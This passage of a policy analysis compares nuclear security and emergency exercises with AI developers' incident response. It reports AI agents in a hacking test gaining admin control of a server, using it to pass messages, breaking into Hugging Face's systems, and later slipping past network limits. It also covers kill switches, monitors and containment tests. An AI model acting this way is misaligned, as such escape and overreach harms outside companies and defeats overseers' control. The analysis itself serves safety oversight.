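Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the decision in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), saying the NRC would never give licensees complete control and would still pick the target. That is clearly true of the current cycle, but the commissioners' memorandum does not specify who will choose the target or supply the attackers after 2028. The NRC's public fact sheet, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), describes licensees' larger part in planning but omits the more important change, the later move to observation.

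By June 2028, the staff must send the commissioners a plan for the transition as an information paper, which does not ask for a vote. Morgan Lewis points out that most future changes to reactor oversight will also reach the commissioners only as information, unless a majority of them decides that a change is a policy matter. In 1998 managers cancelled the tests without involving the commissioners, and the staff could again settle much of the detail without a vote. However, the commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if licensees' performance declines significantly.

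The NRC released the record of the commissioners' votes on 3 April and issued a new force-on-force inspection procedure on 5 June. On 9 June it held an online meeting about the revised security inspections, where it took questions but did not seek comments to inform a decision. By late August the commissioners had made no further decision on force-on-force tests, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2026 Commission Papers* (2026).

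### An exercise without winners or losers

The NRC is also dropping the words "effective" and "ineffective", and a defeat no longer counts as a finding by itself. The licensee must still record and correct the weaknesses, and inspectors can check the corrections later. The NRC can still act on other failings it sees during the exercise.

The staff argue that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over scenarios. A licensee that expects the result to count publicly against its industry has a reason to challenge every difficult part of an attack plan. Simulation can also make the result unfair, for example when controllers stop the action for safety and the guards use the pause to regroup. Groom expects both sides to learn more once they stop worrying about who won.

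This is plausible, but the staff offered no figures showing that licensees learned less because of the labels. The penalty was already mild, since a defeat brought only a green finding. The change also saves little work, because the staff estimate about two hours of paperwork per case and guards lost only eight exercises from 2018 to 2025. The staff also acknowledge that the change may make people think licensees are less accountable.

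The greater loss is information. The public can see how often guards lose in the NRC's annual report to Congress, but the NRC will have to change the report's format because inspectors will no longer formally determine outcomes. If guards do worse after the NRC hands over the exercises, outsiders may have no consistent series of results to show it.

The NRC could have removed the penalty for a defeat by issuing no finding, while inspectors still recorded whether the attackers destroyed the complete target set and published the yearly total. Licensees would have had less to fear from a hard test, and Congress could still have compared one year with the next.

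### What the change saves

The staff estimate that a force-on-force inspection now takes 393 hours of inspectors' time. Under their proposal, it would have taken 144 to 208 hours, depending on who wrote the scenarios.

| Inspectors' hours | Licensee writes the scenarios | NRC writes the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or approving the scenarios | 32 | 96 |
| Evaluating two exercises | 112 | 112 |
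| Total | 144 | 208 |
| Total with one exercise | About 112 | About 176 |

Comparing the proposed figures with 393 hours overstates the saving, because 393 is the nominal figure for the present inspection and the proposed figures are minimums. The present minimum is 92 hours a year, or 276 over three years. The last row of the table also omits the time needed to inspect a licensee-run exercise, which the staff wanted to drop and the commissioners kept.

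The NRC could save most of the inspection time without giving licensees a larger role. If it wrote every scenario itself, each inspection would take 185 fewer hours than the present 393, mainly because inspectors would spend less time on planning. Letting the licensee write the scenarios saves another 64 hours per inspection. At the 17 power plants the NRC tested in 2025, this would have saved 1,088 hours, or roughly half of one employee's working year. The agency is giving up a safeguard to save very little inspection time, although the industry may also save money by planning exercises in its own way.

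### Does the law allow it?

Lyman calls NEI's request to replace NRC-run inspections "legally dubious". In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he argues that the conflicts of interest violate the NRC's mandate from Congress. He compares the future exercises to professional wrestling.

Section 170D does not clearly require the NRC to run the exercises itself. It requires the NRC to "conduct" evaluations that "include" force-on-force exercises. The NRC could argue that it conducts an evaluation whenever its inspectors assess a plant's defences, even if the licensee organizes the mock attack. Critics can reply that the exercise is part of the evaluation, so the NRC must conduct that too. The history supports the critics, because Congress acted after the industry had proposed running the tests itself. But Congress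 did not write that the NRC must lead every exercise, though it could have.

The clause on conflicts of interest is a harder problem for the NRC. The clause lets the Commission decide which measures are necessary and appropriate, so the agency does not have to keep its present safeguards. But the agency must still mitigate any conflict that could influence the results, and a company that plans an attack on its own guards has an obvious one. If the NRC drops the independent attackers and the standard equipment, it will need to explain what replaces them. Inspectors are a partial answer, since the Inspector General thought in 2006 that they could detect irregularities, but at that time they were watching attacks that the NRC had planned.

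The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection to the staff's February paper, but that paper kept NRC-led exercises and required the agency to approve every scenario. Their view is therefore little help to the Commission in deciding whether to end those exercises. The April memorandum contains no legal argument for ending them.

### Can a plant plan a fair attack on itself?

Groom mainly argues that licensees know their plants better than the NRC does, so their scenarios will be more realistic. An engineer who has worked at a plant for 20 years may know about a route that no visiting inspector would find, but would also know which routes to leave out of the scenario. During the current cycle the NRC limits that freedom by choosing the target and the direction of attack, but smaller details can still decide the outcome. If the scenario gives the attackers four minutes to break through a door that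 they could breach in one, the guards gain three minutes.

The staff recognized some of these risks, warning that the quality of licensee-written scenarios could vary from plant to plant, that the scenarios could cause a new kind of dispute between the NRC and licensees, and that the public might doubt the tests' independence. NRC chairman Ho Nieh has defended the wider cuts in security oversight by describing nuclear plants as "among the most hardened" industrial facilities in the country, according to E&E News' *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*. That may well be true, but the plants built those defences while the NRC was running the tests, so their record cannot show how well they would maintain them under a different kind of test.

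The staff used the biennial emergency exercise as one of their models. Licensees already write the scenarios for those exercises, and NRC inspectors spend 10 to 12 hours reviewing each one. The staff also wanted to copy the exercises' emphasis on licensees finding their own mistakes.

The licensee can acceptably write the scenario for an emergency exercise because much of the grading does not depend on how hard the scenario is. The two 15-minute limits apply whatever the accident. FEMA and the offsite authorities also take part, and they have their own reasons to want a useful rehearsal. The difficulty of a mock attack, however, depends mostly on the attackers. If they are slow, predictable or badly equipped, the guards will win, and no fixed time limit will show that the win was easy. Few outsiders see the mock attack, so few could object that it was too easy.

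The NRC is lenient about mistakes in emergency exercises, but it also penalizes licensees whose critiques miss them. In its paper on force-on-force exercises, the staff removes the finding for a defeat but proposes no matching penalty for a licensee that overlooks why its guards lost. Such a penalty would give licensees a stronger reason to examine their defeats honestly.

DOE's tests of its own sites, which the staff also studied, offer a better way to use local knowledge. Specialists at each site write a catalogue of attack scenarios, and a federal security official there approves them. A separate DOE assessment team then selects one for the test, so the site's planners do not decide which attack their guards will face. The staff noted that the system does not fit the NRC exactly, because DOE is testing government facilities.

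After 2028 the NRC could likewise pick the targets and routes, have the licensee write several scenarios for them, and choose among those scenarios. The attackers would still need to come from outside the plant, and the NRC would need the power to reject a team that did not try hard enough. The NRC staff could include both conditions in the plan due to the commissioners by June 2028.

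## What must AI developers rehearse today, and who checks?

The main laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union do not require developers to hold emergency exercises. They require developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents, and the EU also requires them to test their models. A developer can comply with all these laws without ever checking how quickly its staff would stop a dangerous model or warn the people at risk.

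In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own.) Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's staff had investigated an alert about agents in the same kind of test and decided they did not need to stop the test.

### Three activities that people call testing

| | What it examines | Example | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
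|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | What a model can do and how it behaves | Measuring how well a model finds and exploits software flaws | Analysing how a reactor design behaves in an accident |
| Security test | Whether barriers keep attackers out, or keep a model in | Setting agents to look for a way out of a closed test environment | A force-on-force exercise |
| Response exercise | Whether people notice an emergency, stop it and warn others in time | Simulating an alert at 3 am and timing the decision to halt a training run | A biennial exercise |

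The July break-in involved all three subjects. OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking ability, and the barriers around the test environment failed. The damage then depended on how quickly people understood what was happening, and neither a model evaluation nor a test of the barriers would have measured that speed.

Security tests at AI developers are only loosely comparable to those at nuclear plants. A force-on-force exercise tests a plant's fences and guards together, whereas an AI developer can test its barriers with software alone. It may therefore run security tests every day without any of its staff having to make a decision.

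### What the laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they would respond to a critical safety incident. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the law sets no rigid testing regime. A developer therefore needs a response plan but does not have to rehearse it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent.

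The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the bill text. The office coordinates the state's planning for an accident at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, so it has experience with evaluated exercises, but SB 53 does not give it authority to hold one for an AI developer.

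New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The final version dropped the third-party audit included in earlier drafts but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could supply all four without revealing how long its staff took to notice the problem or stop it.

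The 72 hours may also start late. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which Governor Kathy Hochul counts them from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. Under that wording, a developer that took three weeks to understand an alert could still report on time. A nuclear licensee's first 15-minute clock, by contrast, starts as soon as the evidence is available.

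The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce any large-scale risks they find. Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay and keep their models and infrastructure secure. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

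| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Safety plan | Required | Required | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Model evaluation | Developer describes its own approach | Developer describes its own approach | Required |
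| Emergency exercise | Not required | Not required | Not required |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet its obligations in California and the EU. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it includes an incident response plan with standard steps for investigating, containing and reporting a problem, and the company formally reviews the framework at least once every 12 months. An annual review can catch an outdated procedure, but it is much less likely to reveal, for example, that the only person with authority to stop a training run can't be reached at night.

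The Illinois legislature has gone further on security by passing a bill that requires an annual third-party audit of developers' security safeguards and incident reports within 72 hours, according to CPO Magazine. An auditor could ask for evidence of response exercises, but could also examine the safeguards without watching anyone use them.

### Would a kill switch law require drills?

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 left the requirement out, but the July break-in revived the idea.

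Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes two bills in Congress that differ on who would decide whether to shut down a dangerous AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut down such a system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill in September.

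Newsom's executive order of 18 September comes closer to requiring a recurring test. It directs California officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. How much this achieves will depend on what the officials check. They could confirm only that a command stops a model, which would be like testing a plant's sirens. Or they could also test the developer's staff, by giving them an ambiguous alert and timing the response from the first warning to the shutdown.

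Rehearsal would matter even more if a cabinet secretary could order a shutdown. The department and the developer would have to agree on what the evidence meant, perhaps within minutes, and the officials might know little about the system.

Some experts doubt that a switch would be enough. Large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep running if any one part fails, and a developer may not control all of them. An exercise could reveal which copies of a model the developer cannot stop, which is a good reason to hold one.

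### How OpenAI responded to the July break-in

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives enough dates to follow the response much as an exercise evaluator would.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity. Staff trace it to agents in a hacking evaluation, and the on-call team advises that the evaluation does not have to stop. |
| 5 July | After an internal software server fails, responders discover that agents had gained administrator control of it. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
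| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI does not know. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a security incident. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the incident has affected its data. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved, informs Hugging Face and begins to contain them. |
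| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible. |

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood the problem. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they contacted Hugging Face the same day. The agents had first got into Hugging Face's systems nine days earlier, and Hugging Face had already found the intrusion on its own.

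The mistake on 27 June is the most instructive because the detection worked. Responders traced the activity to a specific evaluation and saw that the agents were using the server as an improvised message board, but they let the evaluation continue. When responders repaired the server in July, the incident response leaders did not realize how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

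This would be like a nuclear plant operator reading the instruments correctly and then declaring too low an emergency class. In August, OpenAI was still developing triggers, similar to a plant's emergency action levels, that would define which model behaviour staff must escalate and how they should respond.

OpenAI also argues that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but the team would still have had to act on the alert.

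Hugging Face first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safety guardrails blocked much of the work, Fortune (2026) reports. The team then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A practice incident could have exposed this problem in advance, just as exercises at Indian Point exposed faulty telephones.

The two companies took several days to realize that they were investigating the same attack. They made the connection on 20 July, when they compared the stolen credentials each had found and some matched. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. A nuclear licensee practises with the same few governments every two years, but an AI developer cannot know in advance which company its agents might attack. It can at least rehearse how staff would identify a victim and reach someone there who can act.

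It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody appears to have been hurt. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A regulator that learned only of incidents meeting this definition would miss many of the smaller failures that exercises are good at finding.

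### From a 30-minute rule to a 35-second stop

OpenAI's most serious monitoring alerts now page responders at any hour. Under a time limit set after the break-in, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Like the nuclear rule on classification, this limit does not let staff postpone the decision until they are certain.

A real incident tested these arrangements on 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its report. An agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

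Under the announced 30-minute rule, staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the first question, unless they had shown the alert to be false. It ran for about 162 minutes. The response was still far faster than in July, and OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. An exercise in which the automatic stop was made to fail might have revealed sooner that the rule did not ensure a timely pause.

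OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is designed to stop the models' output if the system itself fails. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the stop works at the level of the computing infrastructure, so researchers don't need to build a stop function into their own programs. The 35 seconds come from a delay in rechecking permissions, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate.

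This improvement addresses the kind of technical failure that occurred in September. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the model. If staff took the full 30 minutes to decide, the switch would account for about 2 percent of the time between the page and the halt. On 27 June, a faster switch would have made no difference, because the on-call team did not want to stop the evaluation.

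OpenAI also tests its containment continually by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break through the barriers. These tests are demanding because the attackers are the systems that the barriers must contain, but they do not measure whether a tired engineer would halt an expensive training run on incomplete evidence. The new response protocol in OpenAI's August report covers escalation triggers, reporting procedures, the teams involved and who may decide to stop a model, and staff could rehearse all four.

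### Exercises that developers and governments hold by choice

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing dangerous capabilities, explicitly committed the company to running exercises for incident scenarios. The examples included pausing training when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, responding to a security incident involving a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and restricting access to a released model in an emergency.

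Those scenarios would test the right decisions, but the policy did not specify how often Anthropic would hold the exercises or assign an outside body to grade them. The public therefore had no equivalent of FEMA's report on a county to show whether the staff had performed well.

The US government has held exercises with AI companies too. In June 2024 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry for a four-hour tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. It held a second exercise that September and used the lessons in a January 2025 guide to sharing information about such incidents.

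In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario instead of carrying out their duties. This can reveal, with little effort, that two agencies each expect the other to make a phone call. But a tabletop exercise is weak evidence of how fast a company could stop a model, because nobody has to find the right job among thousands or reach an engineer who is asleep. CISA's exercises also concentrated on cybersecurity, so participants who did well in them might still have struggled with an agent misbehaving inside its own developer's network.

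### Who may examine the response?

OpenAI asked two outside organizations to investigate the July incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, joined them. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

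The investigation focused mostly on how the agents behaved from 7 to 13 July. Its scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, the earlier incidents in training, and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. The 27 June decision and the response of 19 and 20 July fell outside the main period. As a result, the main public account of how well OpenAI's staff responded comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI had hired it as an adviser.

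NRC inspectors at a biennial exercise focus on the staff's response and the company's critique of it, neither of which METR's investigation covered. METR's work was valuable for a different purpose, because staff need to understand why agents misbehave before they can prevent it. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the findings. Even these investigations might not assess the staff, because METR's questions concern the models' motives and how training produced them.

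OpenAI has also started to disclose more incidents itself. In September it published six reports of concerning model behaviour under a voluntary scheme described in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. This encourages staff to report problems, much as the NRC's lenient treatment of self-reported mistakes does, but the company makes the final choice rather than an outside inspector.

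Two arrangements give outsiders more lasting access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

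Evaluators with this kind of access could be well placed to judge a response exercise, because they would know the company's systems and might already be in the building when a real alert arrived. But all four organizations are known mainly for studying AI models, and judging how people handle an emergency is a different skill. At OpenAI, an assessor may also watch incident response only if the agreed scope allows it.

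Nuclear plant licensees have a legal duty to hold an exercise every two years, so NRC inspectors have one to observe. An assessor embedded at an AI developer can observe only the exercises the developer chooses to run, and if the assessor finds the response too slow, the developer decides whether to repeat the exercise.

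## Which parts of the nuclear system could apply to AI developers?

Researchers have proposed emergency exercises for AI developers since at least 2025, mostly as good practice rather than a legal duty. They seldom specify who would grade the exercises or what would happen after a bad result. The nuclear system has detailed rules for both. Some parts of that system would suit AI developers with little change, but others depend on a reactor having a licence, a fixed site and well-studied accidents.

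### What have researchers and lawmakers proposed?

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, urges developers to set clear escalation procedures and hold regular training exercises to make sure the procedures work. The report concerns incidents in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. It recommends the exercises to developers as a voluntary measure, and incident reporting is the only measure it suggests governments consider making mandatory.

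*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that existing incident response methods do not fit the particular risks of the most capable AI. It calls for tabletop exercises and operational exercises, in which staff carry out their tasks. The scenarios would include model theft and tampering with training systems.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) makes the proposal closest to a graded exercise. One team would stage an attack, such as an insider trying to steal data through a developer's internal agent, and another team would respond. Evaluators would measure how quickly the defenders assessed the problem, whether they adopted countermeasures, how well they disclosed the incident, and how long the intruder remained. The exercises would be used to compare the paper's proposed early-warning system with current practice, not to judge whether a particular company is ready.

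Some developers say they already hold drills. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment to regular safety drills from the framework of the chipmaker NVIDIA. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, while Anthropic declined to comment. Curi also found that the industry's planning for an AI catastrophe focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, which does not test whether an engineer can stop a model at night.

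The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to stop a model and cut off its users, but not to rehearse doing so. After ordering a shutdown, officials would verify it through an audit, system data or an on-site inspection. The first outside check of a developer's kill switch could therefore come during a real emergency. A short amendment could fix this, because the bill already requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue rules every year on shutdown capability.

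The bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, gives a good reason for such an amendment, though he doesn't propose one. He writes that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", and the same reasoning applies to trying a procedure for the first time. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he wants Congress to pass the bill in the weeks before newly elected members take their seats. Curi reported in October that company executives saw no chance of AI regulation passing at that time.

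### The seven parts and their AI counterparts

None of these proposals copies the whole nuclear system. The counterparts in the table are inferences from what each nuclear part does.

| Nuclear system | AI counterpart | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | A legal duty to hold exercises, backed by fines or limits on using a model | No |
| Emergency classes with time limits | Shared incident levels, with a set number of minutes for each decision | Only in research proposals and companies' own rules |
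| Named skills | A list of tasks that staff must demonstrate | Partly, in companies' response procedures |
| Outside evaluator | Inspectors with a legal right to watch | No, though some evaluators have access by agreement |
| Graded critique | An outside comparison of the developer's review with the evaluator's notes | No, though OpenAI has published reviews of its incidents |
| Remedial exercise | A repeat before the developer may expand its use of a model | No |
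| Participation by offsite authorities | Joint exercises with government agencies and companies that an incident could harm | Only voluntary exercises |

### A duty without a licence

Unlike a nuclear plant, an AI developer in most countries needs no licence to train or release a model, so a legislature would have to attach the duty to hold emergency exercises to something other than a licence, such as the developer's size. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and that earn the companies offering them at least $500 million a year.

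Fines could replace the threat to the licence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the bill's maximum penalties as $2 million a day for failing to meet the kill switch requirement and $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. A developer with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, so the smaller fine would cost it 2 percent of its daily revenue. If a missed exercise brought only that fine, a large developer in a hurry might choose to pay it rather than hold the exercise.

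A better precedent is the NRC's 5 percent power limit on new reactors with an uncorrected offsite deficiency. An AI regulator could let a developer keep testing a new model on a small scale but forbid its release until the developer's staff passed a repeat exercise. Each week of delay would cost the developer money, giving it a reason to improve quickly, and existing customers would keep their service. The repeat exercise would also be much cheaper than a nuclear one, since it might need only a dozen staff and a simulated network.

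### Incident classes, time limits and skills

Nuclear plants use preset thresholds to classify emergencies, but AI developers have no shared equivalent. Somani and colleagues found that there is no clear definition of when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

Researchers have started to write severity scales for AI loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluator Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes three severity classes and matches each to countermeasures. In the lowest class, responders might isolate the system or rely on an automatic kill switch. In the middle class, governments might order emergency shutdowns or disconnect parts of national networks. In the highest class, they might turn off power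 supplies and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

Gruetzemacher's scale starts too high for most exercises, because it covers only incidents in which regaining control is at least extremely costly. OpenAI began to contain its agents within a day of investigating them in July, so that break-in might not even reach the lowest class. An AI scale would also need low classes, like the nuclear "unusual event", because staff are most likely to face a small, ambiguous incident first.

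Lawmakers also have trouble defining an incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which summarizes a discussion among 36 experts, warns that narrow definitions exclude near misses and broad ones produce too many reports. It recommends compulsory reporting of severe incidents and voluntary reporting of the rest. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes events within "structured testing" from its definition, so a developer could argue that agents escaping from a test do not count as an incident. The better reading is probably that agents attacking a real company have left the test, but staff should not have to debate this during an emergency, and an exercise would expose the ambiguity beforehand.

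The time limits in current AI laws apply to reports and are hours or days long. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is much closer to the nuclear limits, but OpenAI wrote it and can change it without anyone else's approval.

The skills to test are easier to name. *AI Security Priorities* recommends standard response procedures for developers, for the companies that use their models, and for regulators. A reasonable minimum for the developer would be to classify the incident, halt the agents, notify the people at risk and preserve the records. The AI Kill Switch Act already includes most of these tasks. After an order, a developer would have to act on the model, preserve its weights and activity data, and notify users as far as practicable.

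### Who would watch and who would grade?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of the works on domestic safety propose a single outside body with a clear mandate for audits or incident response, and some study the NRC as a possible blueprint. Others propose that private auditors under public supervision examine governance and security, while a public body carries out the evaluations that matter most for safety.

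The United States has no such body for AI. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders presented in September would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would also permanently ban AI far more capable than people, so Congress is unlikely to see the department as a modest administrative reform.

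Finding qualified evaluators would be difficult. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) says expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. According to The Future Society's report, disclosure rules are based on the assumption that regulators can interpret what developers tell them and have the authority to act on it, which is rarely true.

Finding evaluators with the right skills is a bigger problem than finding enough of them. The NRC budgets at most 85 hours to inspect a biennial exercise. At that rate, inspecting four exercises a year at each of 10 AI developers would take 3,400 hours, or about two full-time jobs. A regulator could borrow experts for the technical questions and hire people from aviation or nuclear power to judge the response, since they already know how to watch a control room crew work under pressure.

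Grading the developer's critique of its own performance could reduce the need for AI expertise further. Evaluators would compare the critique with their own notes, as NRC inspectors do. They could notice that it left out a 40-minute delay without understanding why a model misbehaved. Nobody could make that comparison for OpenAI's review of the July break-in, because no outside evaluator had watched the staff respond.

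### What would the public authorities do?

Officials in an AI emergency might have to order a shutdown, warn power companies and banks, or help a victim remove intruders, rather than organize an evacuation. Governments have begun to rehearse their response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played the president's senior security advisers and recommended a response to a robot insurgency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members.

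In the European exercises, governments depended on what the developer chose to share. Chatham House (2026), a British institute for international affairs, describes the same problem, writing that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. A joint exercise could test this dependence by having officials ask the developer's real staff for information, then recording how long the answer took and whether the officials could understand it.

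Joint exercises would also force governments to settle who is in charge. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that proposals for kill switches leave unclear who would use them, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* notes that the United States has no federal plan for responding to a system that crosses a dangerous threshold. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, concluded in 2025 that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. Officials can rehearse without such powers, but in a realistic exercise they could only ask the company to act, and it could refuse.

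### An invented AI exercise

The developer, incident and time limits below are imaginary. While testing a new model's hacking skills, the developer learns that agents are acting outside their test environment. Staff work on a simulated copy of the control system, so they cannot stop a real training run by mistake.

The incident is level 1 if agents have left the test environment and level 2 if they have entered someone else's systems. Staff have 15 minutes to classify it, 20 to halt the agents, 45 to notify the regulator and any victim, and 60 to preserve the records. All four periods start when the evidence reaches the developer's systems, even if nobody has read it. Staff can halt the agents before classifying the incident, because a needless pause only wastes computing time, whereas a needless evacuation can injure people.

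| Time | What happens | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | A controller adds a log entry showing agents connecting to an outside address. An alert pages the on-call engineer. | The clocks start. |
| 02:23 | The engineer declares level 1. | Classified in 13 minutes: success |
| 02:29 | The engineer stops the agents named in the alert. | Halted in 19 minutes: success |
| 02:41 | The incident leader phones the regulator's duty officer. | Notified in 31 minutes: success |
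| 02:58 | Staff copy the logs and the agents' messages to separate storage. | Preserved in 48 minutes: success |
| 03:05 | A new log entry shows that other agents, in another data centre, have been inside a hosting company's systems since 02:10. | The clocks start again. |
| 03:24 | The engineer stops these agents by wiping their machines, which deletes their messages. | Halted in 19 minutes: success. Records lost: failure |
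| 03:27 | The incident leader declares level 2. | Classified in 22 minutes: failure |
| 03:46 | Staff reach the regulator and the hosting company's security team. | Notified in 41 minutes: success |
| 04:30 | Controllers end the exercise, and the developer begins its critique. | The evaluator completes a separate list of weaknesses. |

Scored like the nuclear indicator, the staff made six timely and accurate decisions out of eight:

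**6 ÷ 8 × 100 = 75 percent**

At a nuclear plant, a running score that low would bring extra inspections. The evaluator's notes are more useful than the score. Both halts were scored as successes, but the notes show that some agents stayed inside the hosting company's systems for 74 minutes because nobody searched for more agents after stopping the ones in the alert. The notes also show that the fastest way to stop the agents destroyed the evidence of what they had done. The developer could fix that by giving engineers a command that freezes a machine without wiping it.

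If someone who helped write the scenario had mentioned the hosting company to the engineer a week earlier, the engineer would have checked the other data centre immediately, copied the records before wiping anything, and had the company's phone number ready. The staff could then have scored eight out of eight without getting any better at recognizing an unfamiliar attack.

Knowing the storyline in advance can greatly raise the chance of passing. If the pass mark is 90 percent and the exercise has only eight decisions, staff must get all eight right, since seven out of eight is 87.5 percent. If they normally get each decision right 75 percent of the time, and the decisions are independent, their chance of passing is 0.75⁸, or 10 percent. If knowing the storyline raises their success rate to 97 percent per decision, that chance rises to 0.97⁸, or 78 percent. A regulator that saw only the result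 would probably pass a team that would get one in four decisions wrong in a real incident.

### Where does the nuclear comparison break down?

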